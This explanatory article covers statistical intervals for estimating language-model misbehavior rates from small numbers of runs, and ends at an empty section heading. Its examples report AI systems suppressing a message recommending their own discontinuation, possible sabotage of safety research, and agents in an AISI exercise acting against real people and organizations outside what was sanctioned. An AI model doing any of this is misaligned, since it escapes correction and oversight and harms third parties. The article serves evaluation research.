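# Confidence intervals for misbehavior rates measured in small numbers of language model runs

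## What does a misbehavior rate from a few dozen runs tell us?

The misbehavior rate of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) is the probability that the model, put into a given test situation, does something its developers or users would object to. Researchers can't observe that probability directly, so they estimate it by repeating the situation many times and counting how often the model misbehaves. For example, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sorting workplace messages for a chief executive would suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI. The prompt, task and environment together make up a scenario, and a run is one complete execution of the model in that scenario. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each run counts as misbehavior. If 2 runs in 50 do,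 the estimated rate is 4%. A confidence interval is a range around that estimate that allows for chance variation between runs.

Tests like this are propensity evaluations. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do. For example, a model may know how to explain making a bioweapon and still refuse every time. *PropensityBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, sets out to measure a model's "tendency to act, not merely its ability to do so". Asking a model how it would behave takes little effort, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers carry over to agents, which are models fitted with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. An agent works from many emails and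 files instead of a tidy paragraph in a questionnaire, and it can do far more than pick an option. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but if they are right, evaluators have to watch agents at work, which takes much more effort.

### Why runs are few, and why they differ

Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to *Optimal stopping* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The more each run costs, the fewer a team can afford. When AISI measured how far models could get through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the best model had only 10 attempts and finished the attack in 3 of them. That was a capability test, but propensity tests with long tasks face the same limit. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) caps one of its tests at 50 task-scenarios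 by default because each is a long, multi-turn exchange, and uses 8 runs per task in another.

Someone also has to read the transcripts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for models sabotaging safety research and used a second model to flag suspicious runs. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged runs and found only false alarms. With no confirmed sabotage to tune the automatic judge on, the team relied on manual review. Designing scenarios takes labor too. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their first versions and had to rework them until some appeared. They still collected more than 600,000 runs across 23 models. Short tasks and automatic judges make such large samples possible, but they are not feasible when an agent works for hours and an expert has to review what it does.

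Running the same language model twice in the same scenario can give different results, because the model writes one token at a time and normally draws each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest candidate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary by giving coding agents the same 500 software problems ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on more than a third of the problems it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

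Runs still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token. In one pair of runs at that setting, Bjarnason and colleagues found identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model went on to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it then looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes such splits to the servers. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change a sum slightly, and a server may change that order depending on which other users' requests it processes in the same batch. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that tools and scoring also add randomness. All of this evidence comes from tests of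 ability, but the mechanism isn't specific to ability, so one different token can also affect whether a model reports an incident or hides it.

### The binomial model

Statisticians describe a count of this sort with the binomial distribution. Call the true misbehavior rate p, the number of runs n and the number of misbehaving runs k. The probability of getting exactly k is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

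where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are the misbehaving ones. The formula holds under four assumptions:

- The evaluator fixes n without regard to the results. Someone who keeps going until the first misbehavior turns up, and then stops, has broken this one.
- Every run has one of two outcomes, and the judge records the right one.
- The runs are independent: how one turns out does not alter the chances of another.
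- All runs have the same p.

Real evaluations can fail these conditions badly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise, again a capability test, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The pooled rate of 8% doesn't describe any particular model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs also didn't all pose the same problem, since a faulty prompt in some of them led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them. Pooling runs from several scenarios violates the conditions less visibly, but it also calls for a wider interval.

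Suppose all four assumptions hold and a model misbehaves in 2 runs out of 50. There are 1,225 ways to pick 2 runs from 50, so if the true rate is p, the probability of this result is 1,225 × p² × (1 − p)⁴⁸. The formula gives the following probabilities for different values of p.

| True rate | Exactly 2 in 50 | 2 or fewer | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 98.6% | 8.9% |
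| 4% | 27.6% | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 96.6% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A true rate of 4% best fits an observed count of two misbehaving runs in fifty. A model with that rate would produce exactly two in just over a quarter of such experiments, and none in 13% of them. Rates of 1% and 10% would each produce two about one time in thirteen, so we cannot use this result to distinguish a model that misbehaves once in a hundred runs from one that does so once in ten. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 20% or one in a thousand.

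### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error measures how much the observed rate would vary if someone repeated the experiment many times. For independent runs it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. With 50 runs and a true rate of 4%, it is 2.8 percentage points, so the typical error is not much smaller than the rate itself. Because of the square root, halving the standard error to 1.4 points takes four times as many runs, or 200. Since p is unknown, evaluators have to substitute an estimate. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, relies on this substitution and is unreliable for rare behaviors.

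A confidence interval is the set of possible true rates under which the observed result would not be too surprising. For a 95% interval, the usual rule rejects a rate if, under that rate, a result at least as extreme in the direction observed has a probability below 2.5%. The table shows that a rate of 20% would yield two or fewer misbehaving runs about once in 800 experiments, so the rule rejects it. A rate of 10% would do so in 11% of experiments, so it stays in the interval. The rule also keeps 1% and rejects 0.1%. Other tests reject slightly different sets of rates, which is why there are several intervals for the same data.

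The 95% confidence level describes the method. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with the idea that 95% intervals, computed repeatedly in valid applications, will contain the true value 95% of the time on average. If a thousand teams each ran the same model 50 times and computed an interval, their intervals would differ because their counts would differ, but about 950 should contain the true rate. The share that actually does is the method's coverage, which need not equal the stated confidence level. A count out of 50 can take only 51 values, so a method can produce only 51 intervals, and its coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes.

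Once a team has published a 95% confidence interval, that interval either contains the true rate or does not, as Greenland and colleagues insist, so the 95% is not the probability that the rate lies inside it. Giving a probability for the rate itself also requires a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before anyone ran the test. Suppose that only rates of 1%, 4% and 10% were possible, and that the model misbehaved in 2 of 50 runs. A reader who thought the three rates equally likely beforehand should now give the 1% rate a probability of 18%. A reader who had good reason to expect misbehavior to be rare, and began with 90% on the 1% rate, 8% on the 4% and 2% on the 10%, should now give the 1% rate a probability of 74%, even though the data and the confidence interval are the same. Statisticians call a range that does carry such a probability a credible interval, and its reliability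 depends on the prior.

Many trained people misinterpret confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read them, with over 5,700 participants in all. In the best-known study, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognized that six statements about an interval were all false, and experience made no meaningful difference. The test was severe, because one of its "false" statements was that we can be 95% confident the true value lies in the interval, which some people surely accept as loose shorthand for the correct definition. Other researchers have also criticized the questionnaire. But two later studies in China gave similar statements to more than 1,800 people, and around nine in ten endorsed at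 least one false statement.

### Three uses of a rate

How much the width of the interval matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is only whether the behavior occurs at all, one run that shows it is enough, provided the judge got it right, which the reader can check in the transcript. AISI took this position on its own incident, saying that the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new" but that it could not yet say how likely it was in other contexts. A scenario that researchers have adjusted until a model misbehaves can also show that the behavior occurs. Järviniemi and colleagues accept such tuning for demonstrating that a safeguard can fail, but object when researchers use the same material to analyze the nature of the misbehavior. A rate from a tuned scenario also applies only to that scenario.

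Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how high the misbehavior rate could be, so the upper end of the interval matters much more than the observed 4%. Two misbehaving runs in 50 are consistent with a true rate of 10%, so a developer who needs the rate to be below 5% has not shown that it is, even though the observed rate is.

Comparing two models is harder still, because both measured rates carry error. Two models that each have a true rate of 4% can easily misbehave in 0 of 50 runs and 4 of 50 runs, or 0% against 8%, since the standard error of the difference is 3.9 percentage points. Even a fourfold gap, 2 in 50 against 8 in 50, is borderline. The probability of a gap at least that large between two equally prone models (the P value) is just under 5% by the usual large-sample test and 9% by Fisher's exact test, which avoids the large-sample approximation. Checking whether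 the two models' intervals overlap does not settle whether the models differ. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two 95% intervals overlap but a direct test still finds a difference, with a P value of 0.03. The comparison needs an interval for the difference itself. Detecting small differences takes far more than a few dozen runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement on their coding problems requires about nine passes through all 500, or 4,500 runs for each agent.

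## Why does the textbook interval fail for rare behaviors?

For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the textbook interval extends from −1.4% to 9.4%. It includes negative rates, which are impossible, and zero, which is impossible for a model that has misbehaved twice. It also excludes a true rate of 10%, although 2 misbehaving runs in 50 are consistent with that rate. For 0 in 50, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but 50 clean runs don't prove that the model never misbehaves.

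### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Its derivation starts from the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. If each misbehaving run scores 1 and every other run scores 0, the observed rate p̂ = k/n is such an average. The curve centers on the true rate p, and 95% of it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the center. So in about 95% of experiments

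|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Whenever p̂ lies within that distance of p, p lies within the same distance of p̂. An interval that extends this far on either side of the observed rate would therefore contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Since p is unknown, the Wald interval puts the observed rate in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When 2 of 50 runs show the behavior, the estimated standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 5.4 points. When 0 of 50 do, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/50), which is zero.

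Estimating the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true rate p does little harm when p is near 50%, because p(1 − p) hardly changes there: it is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.24 at 40%. Near zero, p(1 − p) is almost proportional to p, so seeing half as many misbehaving runs makes the standard error about 30% smaller. An unusually low count therefore both lowers and narrows the interval, when it would need to be wider to reach the true rate.

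### Coverage at a true rate of 2%

To calculate this method's coverage by hand, we compute the interval for each possible count, then add up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. If the true rate is 2% and a team runs the model 50 times, the probability of seeing no misbehavior is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, and the binomial formula gives the probabilities of the other counts.

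| Misbehaving runs in 50 | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0% to 0% | no |
| 1 | 37.2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | yes |
| 2 | 18.6% | −1.4% to 9.4% | yes |
| 3 | 6.1% | −0.6% to 12.6% | yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 15.5% | yes |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.7% to 18.3% | yes |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | starts at 3.0% or higher | no |

The interval contains the true rate only when one to five runs misbehave, so its coverage is about 64%, not 95%. If a thousand teams tested this model, about 364 would publish an interval of 0% to 0%. Replacing negative lower limits with zero doesn't change the coverage, because no true rate is negative.

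Nearly all of the misses are too low. The interval lies entirely below the true rate in 36% of experiments and entirely above it in about one in 2,000. These low misses are the main concern for a release decision. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the upper end of the interval is below 1%. This model misbehaves at twice that rate, but it would still pass 36% of the time.

The probabilities in the table look nothing like a bell curve, so one might blame the normal approximation. Most of the fault lies with the estimated standard error, though. At a true rate of 2% the correct standard error is 1.98 points, so an observed rate of 0% is only about one standard error too low, which is unremarkable. If an evaluator somehow knew the correct standard error and used it for every count, the interval would contain 2% whenever zero, one or two runs misbehaved, which happens 92% of the time.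 (The Wilson interval, one of the standard remedies, exploits this by computing the standard error at each candidate rate.)

Coverage gets worse as the behavior gets rarer. With 50 runs, it is 87% at a true rate of 4%, but 39% at 1% and 22% at 0.5%, because at those two lower rates most experiments find no misbehavior. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed number of runs, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate falls towards zero. They also compared the average lengths of four kinds of interval for a sample of 25, and the Wald interval was the shortest at true rates below about 13%. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of precision would therefore prefer the Wald interval at low rates, where it is least reliable.

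### Why one more run can lower the coverage

The problem eventually fades as the number of runs grows, but Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises and falls along the way. With a sample of 100, the 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Six hits in 100 give an interval that ends at 10.65%, so once the true rate passes that point, samples with six hits no longer count towards coverage, which falls by about four percentage points.

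The jumps in coverage are bigger with fewer runs. One misbehaving run in 50 gives an interval that ends at 5.88%, so coverage drops from 94% at a true rate of 5.8% to 80% at 5.9%.

The same thing happens when the true rate stays fixed and the sample grows. Brown and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% rate, chosen with factory defects in mind but also plausible for a rare misbehavior. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then falls to 79.2% at 592, because the interval from an experiment with exactly one hit now ends just short of 0.5%, and 15% of experiments have exactly one hit. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953, then falls to 85.2% at 954, when intervals from experiments with exactly two hits also start to fall short. For a behavior with a true rate of 2%, the first of these drops comes at the 148th run, which takes coverage from 94.6% to 79.5%. The observed rate is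 no less accurate with the extra run, but the interval is slightly narrower, so in experiments with one hit it no longer reaches the true rate.

Since evaluators don't know the true rate, they can't choose a number of runs that happens to give good coverage. Every ordinary method has some jumps in coverage, but they are smaller with better methods.

Brown and colleagues reviewed the small-sample warnings in 11 popular statistics textbooks and found them inadequate. A typical rule allows the Wald interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, meaning that the evaluator should expect at least five runs with the misbehavior and five without it. At a true rate of 2%, that takes 250 runs. Evaluators can't check whether they meet the rule, because it depends on p, the unknown true rate. Even if they do meet it, coverage can be as low as 87.5% in very large samples with five expected misbehaving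 runs, and 92.6% with ten.

Some textbooks apply the rule to the observed counts instead, which an evaluator can check. Brown and colleagues call this version useless, because coverage describes how a method performs over all the counts that might occur, including those the rule excludes. This is a little harsh, since using the Wald interval when at least five runs misbehaved and another method otherwise is a well-defined procedure with its own coverage. But the evaluator then needs the other method when fewer than five runs misbehave, which is the case that matters here, and might as well use it throughout. Brown and colleagues conclude that the Wald interval should not be used at all. In a comment printed with their paper, the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull agreed that it is seriously deficient, and called this unfortunate because it is the simplest interval to teach.

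### Simulations of language model evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), tested the Wald interval under conditions meant to resemble language model evaluations. Their basic experiment simulated independent questions that a model gets right or wrong, which is mathematically the same as simulating independent runs that do or don't show misbehavior. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the whole exercise five times. Because they knew each true rate, they could count how often each method's interval contained it.

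The Wald interval contained the true rate less often than its stated confidence level at all the small sample sizes. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian credible interval did well on the same data.

Bowyer and colleagues go rather far in calling an average coverage of 92.5% "fairly catastrophic", but that average is much too favorable for rare behaviors. When true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about one in twenty is below 5%, and most of the rest are in the middle of the range, where the Wald interval works tolerably well. For 100 runs, the coverage calculated directly is 88% at a true rate of 5% and only 63% at 1%.

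An appendix to Bowyer and colleagues' paper tests other true rates, but not very low ones. Of the three other distributions tested, the one nearest zero centers on about 17%. They also ran the simulation with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Wald formula treats successes and failures alike, so 95% accuracy is equivalent to a 5% misbehavior rate, the lowest that the fixed-rate tests cover. A safety evaluator trying to show that a rate is below 1% is well outside this range.

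Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, also objects that averages in older statistical work hide poor performance near 0 and 1. The study instead simulated every sample size from 1 to 100 with every whole-percentage rate from 1% to 99%, and counted the combinations in which coverage reached the stated level. The 95% Wald interval reached it in about 14% of combinations, and the Wilson interval in about 61%. This count makes the Wald interval look worse than it is, because a coverage of 94.9% counts as a failure, but the gap between the two methods is still large. Extending the sample sizes to 1,000 raised the Wald interval's share only to 62%.

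The interval's other faults also appear in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed Wald intervals for several models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some intervals had no width, and others extended past 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues state that the lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). For 50 runs that threshold is 7.1%, so a team that sees one, two or three misbehaving runs will get a negative lower limit.

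### Why the bootstrap fails too

Many evaluators would turn to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. A computer draws 50 results at random from the original 50, returning each one before drawing the next, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It records the misbehavior rate in this resample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. In the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, the interval is the middle 95% of the recorded rates. The method relies on resamples differing from one another about as much as repeated experiments would.

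For 2 in 50, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 10%, which is more sensible than the Wald interval because it has no negative part. But if none of the 50 runs misbehaved, the list contains only zeros, so every resample does too, and the interval is again 0% to 0% no matter how many resamples are drawn. At a true rate of 2%, the bootstrap misses in the same 36% of experiments as the Wald interval, so its coverage can't exceed 64% either.

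Even with 10,000 resamples per dataset, Bowyer and colleagues' simulations found coverage well below the stated level in small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, used simulations to compare seven methods for samples of 10 to 250 and true proportions from 50% to 95%. The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate. With samples below 50 and high proportions, the Wald interval's coverage sometimes fell to 60% or less. At a true proportion of 95%, the percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached the stated level. A bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness did better but still had problems when the sample was small and the proportion high.

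Anglin suggests fixing this by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. Fifty clean runs then become 52 results with one misbehavior, and the interval is 0% to 5.8%. This kept coverage at or above 95% in all of Anglin's simulations, though these also didn't test anything rarer than the equivalent of a 5% misbehavior rate. The fix is most useful for measures that have no good interval formula. For a plain misbehavior rate, evaluators can use the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

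### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Statisticians had condemned the Wald interval by 2001, but researchers were still arguing about it in 2025. This was partly because many evaluations of language models reported no uncertainty at all, so any standard error was an improvement. To address this, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) first recommended computing standard errors from the central limit theorem. It gave the 95% interval as the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and Anthropic, where Miller worked, repeated the advice in its summary of the paper. Miller also considered bootstrapping unnecessary in simple cases, because the theorem is sufficient when there are many questions.

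That condition matters because the Wald interval becomes unreliable when, for example, only two of 50 runs went wrong, or none did. Miller was writing mainly about ability tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and suggested that new ones should have at least 1,000. The smallest test in the paper's made-up example has 164 questions, and the two imaginary models get about 84% and 87% of them right. Each therefore makes more than 20 mistakes, which is enough for the Wald interval to be a fair approximation.

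Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the formula for small samples, and name Miller's paper among those that recommend or use it. They do not dispute that methods based on the theorem are usually good enough when their assumptions hold. But they see no advantage in choosing the Wald interval, because the alternatives are just as easy to apply, perform no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones. The alternatives also spare the evaluator from having to decide whether a sample is "large enough", which depends on the circumstances and is hard to know beforehand.

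The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither defends the Wald interval for a few dozen runs. Where they still disagree, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case for rare behaviors, and if anything they are too lenient. In their full title, they warn against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". A hurried reader could conclude that it is safe above that number, although they say they chose the wording to avoid implying a fixed cutoff. At a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval still misses the true rate a fifth of the time with 592 runs. The expected number of misbehaving runs, only three in this example, is a better guide to the interval's reliability than the total number of runs.

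Practice is changing slowly. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, adopts the Wilson interval because the Wald interval shrinks to zero width when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that existing guidance is still aimed at large benchmarks and relies on approximations like the Wald interval, while official guidelines now call for confidence intervals without specifying which method suits a small sample. Based on simulations, Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, though some of the newer guidelines still suggest them.

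## How do the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals work, and which should be used?

Each interval contains every possible true rate that a test would not reject, given the observed count. The Wilson interval uses a test based on the normal curve, while the Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 13.5% and the Clopper-Pearson is 0.5% to 13.7%. Both contain the 10% rate that the Wald interval wrongly excludes.

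### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published his interval in 1927. It starts from the same inequality as the Wald interval:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Instead of replacing the p under the square root with the observed rate, Wilson solved the inequality as it stands. The limits are the two rates at which both sides are equal. Writing z for 1.96 and squaring both sides gives

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n

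Since p̂ = k/n, multiplying out and collecting the powers of p leads to a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n = 0

The school formula for quadratics then gives the two limits:

p = [k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 2 misbehaviors in 50 runs, z² is 3.84, so the denominator is 53.84 and the first part of the numerator is 2 + 1.92 = 3.92. The square root is √(1.92 + 0.96) = 1.70, and 1.96 times that is 3.33. The limits are (3.92 − 3.33)/53.84 = 1.1% and (3.92 + 3.33)/53.84 = 13.5%.

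The endpoints of the Wilson interval, 1.1% and 13.5%, each lie 1.96 standard errors from the observed 4%, where the standard error is calculated as if the endpoint were the true rate. That standard error is 1.5 percentage points at 1.1% and 4.8 points at 13.5%, so the interval extends 2.9 points below the observed rate and 9.5 points above it. A candidate rate closer to 50% has a larger standard error, so it can be further from the observed rate before the test rejects it.

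The middle of the interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), or 7.3% in this example. This is the misbehavior rate an evaluator would get by adding about four invented runs to the data, half of them misbehaving. As Anglin explains, the midpoint is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. With 50 runs, one half gets 7% of the weight, and with 500 runs it gets less than 1%. The pull toward one half comes from solving the inequality without the Wald substitution, not from an assumption that more runs took place.

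The Wilson formula also works when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether language models can put a whole reply inside a code block without breaking the formatting. In some conditions, a model failed on all 180 prompts. The Wald interval would be 100% to 100%, but Lee and Kang report a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson avoided the normal curve altogether in 1934. Their interval contains every rate that passes the 2.5% tail test used earlier to reject a rate of 20% and keep one of 10%. Its limits, p_L and p_U, are the rates at which the tail probability is exactly 2.5%:

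P(k or more misbehaving runs, if the rate is p_L) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer misbehaving runs, if the rate is p_U) = 2.5%

For a model that misbehaves in 2 of 50 runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.49% to 13.7%. A model with a true rate of 0.49% would misbehave in two or more of 50 runs 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 13.7% would misbehave in two or fewer 2.5% of the time.

In general, there is no simple formula for solving these equations, but there is a shortcut through the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Write B(q; a, b) for the point that has a share q of the distribution below it. Then

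p_L = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

p_U = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the 95% Clopper-Pearson limits are the beta quantiles B(0.025; 2, 49) and B(0.975; 3, 48), which any spreadsheet can compute. Beta quantiles give the limits because the probability of k or more misbehaving runs, as a function of the true rate, is exactly the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. If no run misbehaves, the lower limit is 0%, and if every run does, the upper limit is 100%.

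Many people call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). Its coverage is at least the stated level and can be well above it, according to *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022), so "exact" does not mean that a 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage.

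The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The interval lies entirely above the true rate only if the observed count is so high that, at that rate, the probability of a count at least that high is below 2.5%. These counts form one upper tail of the distribution, so their combined probability is also below 2.5%. The same argument applies to low counts, so the total probability of a miss is at most 5%.

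The two error probabilities usually add up to much less than 5%, because counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true rate is 2% and there are 50 runs. The probability of four or more misbehaving runs is 1.8%, and the probability of three or more is 7.8%. The test can therefore reject the true rate at a count of four but not at three, so it wrongly rejects on the high side in 1.8% of experiments, below the 2.5% limit. It never rejects on the low side, because even the lowest possible count, zero, occurs in 36% of experiments. The interval therefore contains the true rate in 98.2% of experiments and is wider than a 95% interval needs to be.

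Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that the Clopper-Pearson interval is on average about 1/n longer than the better approximate intervals, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. That is two percentage points with 50 runs and half a point with 200. The 1/n figure is less accurate at very low rates. With 2 misbehaviors in 50 runs, for example, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.9 points longer than the Wilson interval.

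The number of extra runs Clopper-Pearson needs depends on whether the evaluator wants to limit the margin of error or the length of the whole interval. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, calculated that estimating a 1% rate with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points takes 3,300 observations with Clopper-Pearson and 2,500 with Wilson, and they put the general difference at about 40%. Thulin's formula gives only about 2,600 for Clopper-Pearson when the average length of the whole interval is set to 0.8 points. This is probably because the interval extends further above a low observed rate than below it, so bringing the upper limit close to the observed rate takes more runs than making the whole interval short. Because of this asymmetry, Thulin warns against treating half the length as a margin of error.

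### Credible intervals and their priors

A credible interval needs a prior, and statisticians often choose a beta distribution because it makes the calculation easy. If the prior has parameters a and b, and k of n runs misbehave, the updated distribution is another beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding a to the count of misbehaving runs and b to the count of clean runs. The usual 95% credible interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

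Two priors are common. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, makes every rate equally plausible and gives an interval of 1.2% to 13.5% for misbehavior in 2 of 50 runs. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.8% to 12.2%.

Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout so that the interval depends on the evaluation results rather than on strong opinions about the model. They acknowledge that a more informative prior could give a shorter interval, but point out that the choice can be arbitrary and can introduce bias. For rare behaviors, though, the uniform prior is itself a strong assumption, because it gives a 95% probability that the misbehavior rate is above 5% before anyone has run the model. The Jeffreys prior gives 86%. Few evaluators would accept either figure for a safety-trained model. With a few dozen runs, these priors are best treated as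 conventions that happen to produce reasonable intervals.

The formulas closely resemble the Clopper-Pearson ones, and Thulin shows how they are related. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 2 in 50 is exactly the uniform-prior lower limit for 1 in 49, since both have parameters 2 and 49. Its upper limit is the uniform-prior upper limit for 2 in 49. The Clopper-Pearson limits are therefore the uniform-prior limits after removing one misbehaving run for the lower limit and one clean run for the upper, and each removal moves the limit outward. No single prior gives both limits, so *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* describes them as Bayesian limits with two different priors.

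The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues observe that its upper limit is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for half a misbehaving run fewer, and its lower limit is the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for half a run more. For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the Clopper-Pearson formula would use 1.5 runs for the upper limit and 2.5 for the lower. Roughly speaking, the Jeffreys interval removes the extra width that whole-number counts cause, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage.

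### The Agresti-Coull shortcut

In 1998, Agresti and Coull proposed an easy-to-remember method that adds two misbehaving runs and two clean ones to the data, then applies the Wald formula. For 2 misbehaving runs in 50, the adjusted data are 4 in 54, or 7.4%, and the interval is 0.4% to 14.4%. The four added runs approximate the z² of 3.84 in the Wilson formula at 95% confidence, so the two intervals have nearly the same midpoint. Brown and colleagues use a more general version that adds exactly z² runs, which works for any confidence level.

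The shortcut is a little wider than the Wilson interval, and its lower limit can still be negative. With 1 misbehavior in 50 runs, the lower limit is slightly below zero. Replacing a negative limit with zero does not affect coverage.

The following table compares the 95% intervals from all these methods. The Agresti-Coull row uses the version with four added runs.

| Method | 1 in 50 | 2 in 50 | 5 in 50 | 5 in 200 |
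|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.7% to 18.3% | 0.3% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| Agresti-Coull | −0.6% to 11.7% | 0.4% to 14.4% | 4.0% to 21.9% | 0.9% to 5.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 0.8% to 5.7% |
| Uniform prior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 1.2% to 13.5% | 4.4% to 21.4% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
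| Jeffreys prior | 0.2% to 9.0% | 0.8% to 12.2% | 3.9% to 20.5% | 1.0% to 5.4% |

Apart from the Wald interval, the methods give mostly similar results. Their upper limits range from 12.2% to 14.4% for 2 misbehaving runs in 50, and from 5.4% to 5.9% for 5 in 200. Going from 50 runs to 200 makes far more difference than changing the method. In relative terms, the methods differ most in their lower limits for a single misbehaving run, where the uniform-prior limit is about nine times the Clopper-Pearson limit.

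### Where coverage fails

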